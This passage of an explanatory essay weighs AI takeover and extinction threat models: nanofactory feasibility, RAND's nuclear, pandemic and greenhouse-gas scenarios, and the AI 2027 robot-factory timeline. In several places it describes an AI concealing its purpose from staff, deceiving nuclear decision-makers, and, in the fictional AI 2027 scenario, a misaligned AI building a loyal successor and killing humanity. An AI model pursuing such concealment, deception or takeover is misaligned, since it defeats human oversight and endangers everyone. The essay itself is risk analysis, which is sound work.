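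### An estimate of sixty years

From this record, titotal guessed that Drexler-style nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. After placing one pair of carbon atoms, a builder would have to place thousands more without the tools getting stuck, find a steady source of carbon, and give the finished machine its own power and a way to move. Earlier forecasts had been far too optimistic. In the mid-1990s Drexler suggested 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that the technology would arrive by 2010.

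AI could shorten the work, but titotal didn't expect it to replace experiments. Good simulations could take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and people still had to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out why the last experiment had failed. An AI working in secret could hire people to run a laboratory, but then the work would go at a human pace. People would first have to build any laboratory that could run without them, probably over several years. So titotal thought humanity had a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project, "if we bother to look".

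### Carbon on silicon

The investigation described the field as "fairly dead", but the work had continued inside a company. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote three recent papers from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, whose sister company makes banknotes and passports. The Canadian technology news site BetaKit reported that CBN Nano was two years old in 2019. That year the firm began a five-year, $220 million project to commercialize atomically precise manufacturing, according to *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (Henderson, 2019).

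The company's researchers first solved a problem with the scanning tunneling microscope, which moves a sharp needle over a flat surface and measures a tiny electric current between them to reveal where the surface atoms are. The arrangement of the atoms at the end of the needle is much harder to determine. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how they reversed the setup. They moved a flat-topped piece of silicon over a surface dotted with tall molecules, so that each molecule acted as a needle of known structure. The same molecule could image the flat top and then react with it. In their first test, they removed single hydrogen atoms from chosen places.

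In May 2026 the company did what the earlier project had failed to do, though on silicon instead of diamond. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team removed two hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-covered silicon surface to create a reactive spot. They then pressed a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms against the spot and pulled it away, leaving the carbon behind. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair on top of an earlier one, making a chain of four carbon atoms.

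Surface preparation mattered a great deal. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same carbon-carrying molecule on bare silicon, and it deposited its carbon only about half the time. They then replaced the molecule's germanium atom with a carbon atom and shortened its legs. The new version never deposited carbon. It removed a silicon atom from the surface in every trial, which is useful for carving.

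| Operation on silicon | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared spot | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one of the two pairs into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
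| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned molecule | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

These results contradict the claim that placing a single pair of carbon atoms is too hard, but errors still accumulate quickly over many steps. At 93% per step, the chance of completing five steps without an error is about 70%, and the chance of completing a hundred is about 0.07%. At 54%, even five steps succeed less than 5% of the time, and Blue and colleagues found that they could rarely plan more than about five steps on bare silicon. Builders can repair some mistakes, and the same team removed stray silicon atoms left by an earlier step. But a bacterium contains roughly 100 billion atoms, so building a machine of that size would require far better reliability or a lot of automatic repair.

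Placing each carbon pair also uses up one molecule, and the researchers take a new image after every small movement. They placed the carbon in an extremely good vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, while Yudkowsky's machines have to work in warm air and human blood. By the old four-stage plan, the company has completed roughly the first stage, on an easier material, and started the second. Its five-year commercial project should have finished around 2024, so this schedule also proved too optimistic.

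The sixty-year minimum nevertheless looks less secure than it did in 2023. The estimate assumed that almost nobody was working on the problem, but a well-funded company had been working on it for about six years. The company made progress by changing the material, the microscope and the tools, which a forecast based on the difficulties of diamond could easily miss.

### Faster calculation and automated laboratories

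AI has sped up calculation more than any other part of the work. In May 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released a collection of more than 100 million quantum chemistry calculations for training AI models. A trained model can estimate the same quantities about 10,000 times faster than the original method, which would cut a two-week calculation to about two minutes. Researchers can now screen far more designs on a computer than the Nanofactory Collaboration could.

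But a model trained on approximate calculations reproduces their errors. Chemists usually call a method accurate if its energies are within about 0.04 electronvolts of the truth. When Cowie and colleagues pulled their tool away, either of two bonds could break, and their calculated strengths differed by only about 0.06 electronvolts. The bond that had to break for the carbon to stay behind was calculated to be slightly stronger, but in the experiments it broke first more than nine times out of ten. A fuller simulation of the tool and surface together does end with the carbon left behind, but the researchers present it as a proposed explanation of what they saw.

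Calculation worked better when the differences were larger. Blue and colleagues expected their redesigned molecule to favor removing silicon because the bond holding its carbon pair would be stronger, and experiments confirmed this. Better models should therefore reduce the number of designs that need testing. They are less useful when the differences are small, and they can't detect a dirty surface or a tip that has lost its end.

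Automated laboratories are also reducing the time between experiments, though so far mostly in chemistry that is easy to automate. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix and heat powders, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists disputed whether the system had correctly identified what it made. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory over six rounds, and had cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The robots ran thousands of reactions side by side, but they could not start a new round until the results of the previous one were in.

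Atomic construction would involve many more rounds. Suppose a nanofactory needs 500 successive design changes, each dependent on a test of the one before. The work would take nearly ten years at a week per test, or about a year and four months at a day per test, no matter how many laboratories share it. To go faster, an AI would have to shorten the tests or need fewer of them. Simulation and robots can help with both, but somebody still has to synthesize the tool molecules, prepare the silicon, cool the microscope and check what has formed. AI can recognize features in the images and could help steer the tip, so preparation would become a larger share of the time each test takes.

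### Whether thought can replace experiments

Several people replied to titotal that the slow progress of human scientists is weak evidence of what superintelligent AIs could do. Kokotajlo, who gave a million superintelligences even odds of developing powerful nanotechnology within a few years, argued that people in the nineteenth century could reasonably expect heavier-than-air flying machines without knowing how to build one. He also argued that a galaxy of superintelligences with a million years would surely succeed if the technology is possible, and titotal agreed. The remaining question is how many fewer superintelligences, and how much less time, would be enough.

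Kokotajlo divided the inputs into insight, experiments and computing power. He thought a million superintelligences would have plenty of insight, but wasn't sure whether experiments or computing power would limit them. titotal expected experiments to be the limit if the AIs were working in secret.

Their disagreement greatly changes the odds of success. Suppose, for illustration, that success requires somewhere between 1 and 10^10 times as much work as people have done so far, with every power of ten in that range equally likely. If thinking is the scarce input and the AIs can supply a million times as much of it, they have a 60% chance of doing enough. If experiments are scarce and the AIs can run only a hundred times as many, the chance is 20%.

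Another reader, who runs a company trying to build nanomachines, argued that no amount of thinking would be enough by itself. The most accurate methods of quantum chemistry take about 128 times as long when the number of electrons doubles, so they work only for very small systems. Faster methods can have errors larger than the energy differences that determine a reaction's outcome. He said his company had given up on designing everything by simulation first and relied on experiments instead. He expected years of laboratory work, "whether it's done by a human or a thinking machine".

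His opponents replied that experts had made similar claims about proteins. Yudkowsky recalls in *AGI ruin* that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how a protein folds, until DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 did it well. The company head answered that AlphaFold had learned from a huge public collection of protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment. Nobody has such a collection for diamond machine parts or for the reactions that would build them. One critic replied that a superintelligence might notice patterns in existing data that people have missed, or find a class of designs that is easier to predict.

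Neither side could prove its case, but the protein example suggests a middle position. AI replaced much of the laboratory work on proteins, but only after learning from decades of human experiments. An AI developing nanotechnology would have to collect much of the equivalent data first. It could probably learn more from each experiment than people do, which would shorten the work by an amount nobody can now estimate. The AI in Yudkowsky's story builds everything correctly on the first attempt, which would be possible only if it needed almost no new data.

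### Other materials

An AI wouldn't have to use diamond. Kokotajlo put about 50% on some kind of extremely powerful nanofactory eventually existing, but only about 5% on its being made of diamondoid. titotal gave self-copying diamondoid factories a 0% to 10% chance. Allowing for any material, titotal was over 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible, but had no idea how much more impressive. So the two disagreed more about how soon anyone could build such a thing than about what physics allows.

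The success with silicon supports this reply, since changing the material got the experiments moving again. But a different material may make a less impressive machine. One commenter noted that stiffness is supposed to let diamond machines work precisely every time. Softer machines would behave more like living cells, where molecules drift about, each step works only some of the time, and the whole system needs constant repair. Yudkowsky broadly agreed. He said he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to assemble diamond in this way. But ordinary bacteria are already full of covalent bonds, the strong bonds in which atoms share electrons, so the new name gives little information about what the machines would be made of or how anyone would build them.

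In Yudkowsky's story, the AI starts with proteins, which already assemble themselves, and uses them to build the harder machines. Drexler proposed something similar. This approach would spare the AI from building the first tools by hand, but titotal doubted that it would solve the chemistry. A soft protein arm holding a carbon tool would have the same trouble releasing the carbon, and would hold the tool less steadily than a microscope does.

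### Whether the example matters

Many defenders of Yudkowsky said that nanotechnology had never been essential to his argument. Readers disagreed over this defense, and one illustrated the dispute with a story about a ship. Alice says the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When Bob, an expert, shows that the boilers are sound, Alice says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. The reader said that Alice may be right, but that people should trust her prediction a little less than before.

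A defender answered that the original prediction was sabotage, and that an exploding boiler was only one example of how a saboteur might sink the ship. Another defender changed the saboteur to MacGyver, a television hero famous for improvising, and said Bob's report about the boilers wouldn't measurably change his own estimate. The other side replied that if Alice had offered ten methods and all ten had failed, everyone would lower their estimate, so the failure of one must lower it at least a little.

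How much a reader's belief should change depends on how the example was chosen. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% belief that a superintelligence could find some fast and secret way to kill everyone. If Alice's example is the best one available, it might have a 60% chance of surviving scrutiny if that belief is true and 30% if it is false. Learning that the example fails would lower the reader's belief to about 36%. If the example is one of hundreds, with a 10% chance of surviving if the belief is true and 8% if it is false, its failure would lower the belief only to about 49.5%.

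Yudkowsky's example is closer to the first kind. He has used versions of it for more than a decade, and he chose it because of the detailed analysis behind it, so doubts about it should lower confidence in his conclusion somewhat. But experiments on diamond have shown only that one version is difficult for people.

Nanotechnology also matters more to some takeover scenarios than to others. An AI that gains power through politics, or through a company that relies on it, doesn't need a nanofactory. But an AI that kills everyone without warning and then keeps running needs a way to replace human industry that it can prepare almost unseen. Nobody in the discussion offered a worked-out alternative to nanotechnology for that scenario. Several people mentioned ordinary biotechnology, which might kill people but wouldn't make replacement chips.

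### Hiding a nanofactory project

In Kokotajlo's scenario of an obedient nation, the workers would follow instructions and so wouldn't slow the AIs to a human pace. titotal asked why none of those workers would tip anyone off, and why an AI with that much control over people would need nanotechnology.

The company in Ottawa made a serious attempt to build a nanofactory and was open about its aims. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) reported a $40 million public contribution. A member of parliament, Chandra Arya (2019), in *innovation in nano technologies*, told his constituents about "the world's first nano-factory" and 469 new jobs. Yet four years later titotal, who was looking for this kind of research, didn't mention the company. Scientists tend to look for research in journals, and the paper on the company's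 microscope method didn't appear until the end of 2025.

So a project can employ hundreds of people and escape the notice of someone who is looking for it, without trying to hide. This makes it less likely that people would quickly detect an AI's project from its equipment and purchases. An AI could also offer to help a company that already has the equipment and wants faster progress, and then nothing about the laboratory would look suspicious. But the AI would have to hide its purpose from the staff who prepared the samples and tested each new machine, for as many years as the work took. It would then have to get control of the first nanofactory from the people who had paid for it.

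## RAND's three extinction scenarios

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought an AI wouldn't need nanotechnology to kill everyone, because it could use weapons that people already understand. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND examined that possibility in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), which covers nuclear war, engineered diseases and greenhouse gases. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

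Vermeer describes the RAND team's approach in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might cause extinction. The collapse of civilization wasn't enough, because a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so the AI had to leave fewer than that.

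Most public estimates of the danger use a looser definition. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), people who put a number on "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99.99%, while LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI whose own figure is 10% to 20%, calls such numbers wild guesses.

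Vermeer's team also doubted that these predictions help anyone reduce the risk, but experts still make them. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. RAND's scenarios break the question into steps that other people can check, though they can't confirm or refute Hubinger's figure.

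One convincing scenario would refute the team's hypothesis, but failing to find one among three doesn't establish it, because an AI might use some other method. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a scenario could be worrying enough to act on without meeting that standard.

### Nuclear war

Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. That is one for every 11,000 square kilometers of land outside Antarctica, an area the size of Jamaica, so even an AI that launched them all couldn't hit everyone directly. Soot from the fires could cause a nuclear winter, in which less sunlight reaches the ground and harvests fail. But some people would probably survive. Vermeer writes that even strikes on the most flammable targets on the planet would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads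 to contaminate all the farmland.

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team considered three ways an AI could bring about nuclear war. A government might give AI a part in its nuclear decisions. An AI might deceive the people who can order a launch, with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data. Or it might take control of the weapons without permission, most likely through computer networks in a future when safeguards were weak.

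Deception can fail if somebody doubts the data. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false. If the deception worked, everyone would notice the war, and the AI would lose much of its own electricity and hardware. It would then have to find survivors across whole continents. The team found no plausible way for an AI to do all this.

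The RAND researchers still rated deception and unauthorized control as serious risks, as the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, points out in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). They concluded only that a single nuclear winter was unlikely to kill everyone.

### Disease

The team thought a pandemic was a more plausible route to extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, or about a hundred in a city of a million. To leave only 3,000, it would have to kill all but one person in 2.7 million. The team thought deliberate engineering could probably bring the death rate close to 100%. The number of survivors would then depend mainly on how many people the disease never reached.

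They expected people to notice such a pandemic and isolate themselves, which can work. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept ships away, and nobody there died in the influenza pandemic. Neighboring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

An AI would therefore have to pursue isolated communities after the first wave, while the power stations and data centers it ran on were losing their staff. According to The Sociable, the team thought this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. Human helpers might do the earlier work, but they would be dying or hiding too, so the last stage would probably require capable robots. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story has no such stage because everyone dies at the same moment, before anyone can hide.

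The researchers couldn't determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but they couldn't rule it out either. In *Extinction of the human species*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that any extinction threat would also have to outpace people's ability to understand it and respond. He adds that some possible catastrophes are too large to avoid or defend against at present.

### Heating the planet

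The team's clearest extinction threat was a change in climate caused by industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. People could survive ordinary global warming by moving, as far as the poles if necessary. But Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

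The comparison with plastic makes the job sound easier than it is. To make 300 megatons of gas in ten years, the AI would have to produce about 82,000 tons a day, enough to fill 2,700 large tanker trucks. The factories would need raw materials, electricity and permits, and their workers would wonder where the gas was going.

People also monitor the air. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was producing a banned chemical that destroys the ozone layer. About 13,000 extra tons were escaping each year, and the AI's ten-year plan would involve more than 2,000 times as much. Researchers traced much of the chemical to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. But the extra emissions had begun around 2012, so scientists took more than five years to report them, even with a good monitoring system.

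In the version The Sociable describes, the AI stockpiles the gas before releasing it. Air samples would then give less warning, but 300 megatons of it would fill a thousand supertankers. The team concluded that the AI would have to conceal its purpose, its actions and their effects. After the release, the oceans would slow the warming, so people might have years to try to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The AI might have to stop them from doing so.

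The researchers called this a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis, but they weren't sure what AI would contribute to it. The gas would heat the planet no matter who made it, and a government with a large chemical industry could make it too. An AI would first have to get access to other people's factories. This scenario has the most certain effect of the three, but it is probably also the slowest and the hardest to hide.

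### The four requirements

The researchers note that a capable adversary might combine these methods so that no single one had to reach everybody. Survivors of a collapsed society would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. If a disease left 820,000 people alive and a second disaster killed 99% of them, about 8,200 would remain. That calculation assumes the two disasters are independent, but people on a remote island are hard to reach by any method, so many survivors of the first would probably survive the second.

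The team concluded that to cause extinction, an AI would need to intend it, control the necessary physical systems, keep running without human maintainers, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. Vermeer says the plan would fail if any of these four conditions were not met.

None of the three scenarios could reach extinction by accident, so the AI would have to aim for it. An AI that started a nuclear war without aiming for extinction would have no reason to hunt for survivors. But an AI could seek extinction as a means to some other goal.

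Access to physical systems, such as chemical plants and the means to launch missiles, may be getting easier. Franzen reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. A separate RAND paper warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control, and participants in a RAND emergency exercise faced a hypothetical AI that already controlled robots, drones, and water and power supplies. But not everything is connected to the internet, and a hacked chemical plant still needs people to deliver its raw materials.

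Even an AI that didn't care about its own survival would need to run without human maintainers long enough to reach the last surviving communities. Experts dispute how much machinery that would take. Geoengineering may be an exception. The Sociable doesn't list survival among the minimum capabilities for that scenario, presumably because the gas would keep heating the planet after the AI stopped.

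The AI would also need to keep its helpers working and its purpose secret until nobody could stop it. Experiments have shown that AI can change people's opinions and what they buy, but not that it can keep a large project secret for years.

These requirements overlap. An AI good at persuading people could use them to get physical access, and one that could run without maintainers would already control a lot of machinery. Multiplying the four probabilities as if they were independent would therefore understate the risk.

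Vermeer calls each scenario "immensely challenging" because the AI would need all four of these capabilities at once and would still face major constraints. He doesn't rule out extinction, because physics seems to allow it and somebody might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous, and they have seen it scheme and deceive.

He nevertheless opposes shutting down AI development. He argues that people care a great deal about the benefits of AI and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research. This conclusion depends on how much the benefits are worth, which the scenarios don't address, so someone could accept all the team's findings and still favor a halt.

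### Control first, extinction later

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Observatory objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. It doubts that researchers can predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with their chess comparison. Neither argument gives critics a specific plan to examine.

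The Observatory's main objection is that an AI could take control first and then bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". People who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and a country of 9 million surrendered. An AI could likewise take control after a show of strength.

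The bombing of Rotterdam is a poor guide to how many people an attacker must kill to gain control, because German troops had already invaded and were fighting in the city. Later in 1940 German bombers began the Blitz, which killed about 43,000 British civilians, or 0.09% of the population, but no German army had landed in Britain, and it kept fighting. An AI would need some equivalent of an invading army. The Observatory suggests it could manipulate the media until people no longer wanted to resist, or steal money and hire people to do what it needed.

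The German occupation supports the second half of the argument much better. Once the Germans controlled the Netherlands, they had Dutch officials register the country's roughly 140,000 Jews, and they murdered about 102,000 of them. In the comments, a defender of the reply says that a ruler can order some people to kill others, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext. Historical genocides have needed little technology.

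But Allied armies freed the Netherlands within five years, before the Germans could find thousands of Jews who survived in hiding. The Observatory's argument assumes that an AI would face no such deadline, and the same defender says it would have billions of years.

As an illustration, if people under AI rule had a 2% chance of dying out each decade, they would have an 87% chance of dying out within a thousand years. If they also had a 2% chance per decade of regaining control for good, the chance that they would ever die out under AI rule would be only about half. But if people could regain control, the AI would not have achieved a takeover in the sense of control that people can't reverse. An AI that had irreversible control and wanted people dead would not need to act quickly.

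The Observatory says extinction would follow "if desired". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes further and treats extinction as the likely result of AI disempowering humanity. The AI might not need to want people extinct. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions a comparison with other species, which human control over the environment has threatened. People wiped out many species by taking their land, without intending to. RAND's finding that extinction couldn't happen by accident applies to three deliberate campaigns, not to centuries of industry run by an AI with no interest in keeping people alive.

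The safety report also says that losing control of AI wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic, and notes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without making the internet collapse. This comparison doesn't answer the Observatory, because a virus that nobody can remove is very different from a ruler that nobody can remove. But the report adds that researchers have described the path from loss of control to catastrophe only in general terms, and the Observatory adds few details.

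*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people could also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI caused enough disruption. An AI that started a nuclear war might leave nobody in charge, including itself. It would then not have unlimited time to kill the survivors.

### What RAND's answer leaves open

One commenter defended RAND's narrower question. The team had deliberately considered only methods that could kill everyone, the commenter argued, so bringing in loss of control unfairly changed the question. Gaining control wouldn't make nuclear weapons more destructive, and even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools. To the commenter, the obvious way to refute RAND was to describe a strategy that would work. The commenter conceded that the team had probably overestimated how much robots still needed to improve.

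This is a fair defense of the report. But the scenarios don't offer reassurance about AI takeover in general, though people could easily read the report's answer that way. An AI that wanted to rule people would not need to aim for extinction, and it could keep people alive to maintain its machines, so two of the four requirements no longer apply. Dispersal also protects the species much better than it protects governments. An AI that controlled the major governments, armies and data centers would have taken over even if it never reached remote places such as a fishing village in Greenland.

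An AI that ruled people instead of killing them would have to deal with billions of people who could rebel. RAND's team was studying extinction, so it had no reason to examine how hard it would be to keep them under control.

An AI that could start a nuclear war or a pandemic might use the threat to gain control without killing anyone, even if the disaster would fall short of extinction. Vermeer's proposals for fewer warheads and better disease surveillance would weaken such threats, so they could help against takeover as well as extinction. As long as the AI depended on people to maintain it, carrying out the threat could destroy the AI too, so governments might doubt that it would do so and refuse to obey. They would have less reason to doubt the threat if the AI had enough robots to run its own power stations.

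## Building robots at scale: the AI 2027 scenario

The best-known account of how an AI might get enough robots to do without people is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote it with two other researchers, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it for general readers. They tested their ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises and wrote two endings. In the ending where AIs take over, two rival governments give them factories, which people build in full view.

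### From software to factories

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By autumn 2027 its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, and the company's researchers have found signs of this. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. By the end of the year senior officials are consulting Agent-5 for hours a day.

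"AI 2027" describes that December as probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. Yet Agent-5 has no robots then, and it decides against a coup because people could probably still switch it off.

In AI 2027, the robot factories go up in 2028. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and a Chinese AI makes the same argument to Beijing about the United States. Both governments set up special economic zones, where they waive regulations and let an AI plan production. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI come for the high pay, and Agent-5 gives them detailed instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month.

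In 2029 the two AIs negotiate an arms treaty and hand control to a joint successor that secretly serves them both. More zones open around the world, and by early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. RAND's team thought an AI would need capable robots for that stage.

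The order of events matters for the friction argument because the robots make the AI's control irreversible. If the robots took ten years longer, officials would still be taking advice from a misaligned AI, but they could shut it down during those years if they found out what it was doing.

### How the dates have moved

The year in AI 2027's title was the writers' single most likely date for human-level AI, and their medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians had moved to December 2030 and January 2035.

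The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, largely because AI coding agents had improved faster than expected. In its next update, the project moved them slightly earlier again and judged that real progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

If everything since April 2025 happened at 75% of that speed, the zones would reach a million robots a month around April 2030, and the killing would come around April 2032. But the comparison mostly measures software, computing power and revenue, and nobody can check the scenario's predictions about the robot zones yet. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI companies into a national project by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. That matters because the zones also need governments to act quickly.

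The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published in 2026, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. Robots still multiply quickly. According to a footnote that one reader quotes, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or one doubling every 16 months, despite negotiated limits on robot production. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, say growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, with countries capping it at one doubling a year. The group has changed its dates several times, but it still expects factories to be able to multiply about as fast as before.

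### Why factories might copy themselves in a year

The scenario refers readers to Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, for the speed of the robot economy. Forethought's Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make the argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers. They estimate that with today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, nanotechnology shortens the doubling time to days or weeks. The zones of 2028 are mostly in the first stage and moving into the second.

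The estimate for the second stage depends on how long equipment takes to produce its own replacement. The AI Futures Project points out that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This comparison is suggestive, but a car factory doesn't produce the steel and electricity it uses, or build new car factories.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) includes those things. It uses American government tables that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others, adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and assumes that robots and computers do all the work. It then calculates the fastest such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything.

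Suppose an economy has $100 billion worth of mines, factories and robots. Each year, they produce new equipment worth 90% of the stock's value, and 10% of the stock wears out. The stock then grows by 80% a year and doubles in about 14 months. If people consume half the output, the stock grows by only 35% a year and takes 2.3 years to double.

The real calculation gives similar results. If robots cost $30,000 each and factories run at a rate they could sustain in an emergency, the economy doubles in under 11 months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories run no harder than they do now, it doubles in just over two years. With moderate consumption, the doubling time is also around two years.

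These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, with far more mining, metalworking and machinery than any country has now. The author estimates that the United States would take several years to reach that mix. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets each industry choose among existing and historical production methods, which cuts the doubling time to between four and eight months, though going much faster would take new technology.

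### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose companies make 10,000 robots a year and want to make 100 million. They have to multiply their output by 10,000:

log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings

At one doubling a year, this takes a little over 13 years. At one a quarter, it takes 3.3 years.

On either schedule, most of the growth comes at the end. With yearly doublings, output is only 1.3 million after seven years. With quarterly doublings, output is about 6 million one year before it reaches 100 million, so people who waited until robots were common would have little time to react.

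Small changes in the doubling time have large effects. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, because robots improve and help to build factories, all 13.3 doublings take about 4.7 years. If each takes 10% longer instead, because good ore and spare parts run short, the total is more than 25 years. Much of the argument between critics and proponents is about which pattern is more likely.

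### Robot production in 2026

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, April 2026) has the most careful recent figures.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

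Humanoid robot output would reach about 64,000 in 2026 if it kept doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière think this trend is probably an anomaly, since most buyers want the robots for research or marketing and few of the robots can do useful work. The number of robotic arms and similar machines in factories is growing at a much slower rate. Deloitte predicted that the number of industrial robots installed worldwide would rise from 5 million in 2025 to 5.5 million in 2026.

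The scenario's million robots a month is hard to judge because AI 2027 doesn't specify what kind. Companies already make four million robots a month, nearly all of them vacuum cleaners and drones. If the zones make humanoids, or something equally capable, 12 million a year is 750 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. To reach that rate, output would have to double about every four months until the end of 2028.

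Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly manufacturers could scale up humanoid production if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. They think a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million is possible only if things went unusually well. The scenario reaches 12 million two years earlier. Their estimate assumes that ordinary people run the factories and that robots don't help build more robots. The scenario therefore relies on superintelligent management and on robots building robots to save at least two years.

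### The wartime precedent

The scenario's precedent is the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. Denain and Rivière collected growth rates from that war and the war in Ukraine. The last column gives these rates as doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber, WWII | 1.0× | 4.65× | 5 months |
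| American tanks, WWII | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
| American fighter planes, WWII | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, WWII | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| American and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0× | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |

The precedent supports very fast growth, but not quite as fast as in the scenario. On current trends, companies might be making 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. At the growth rate of wartime rubber, the fastest in the table, they would reach 12 million in the second half of 2030. New industries also take time to establish. Even with government money and wartime urgency, Americans needed four years to build their rubber industry from almost nothing.

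Converted car plants would provide enough floor space. Humanoid factories make about as many robots per square foot as car factories make cars, so making 12 million a year would take somewhat more space than the American car industry uses. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require only 40,000 builders and up to 120,000 factory staff.

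### The bottlenecks

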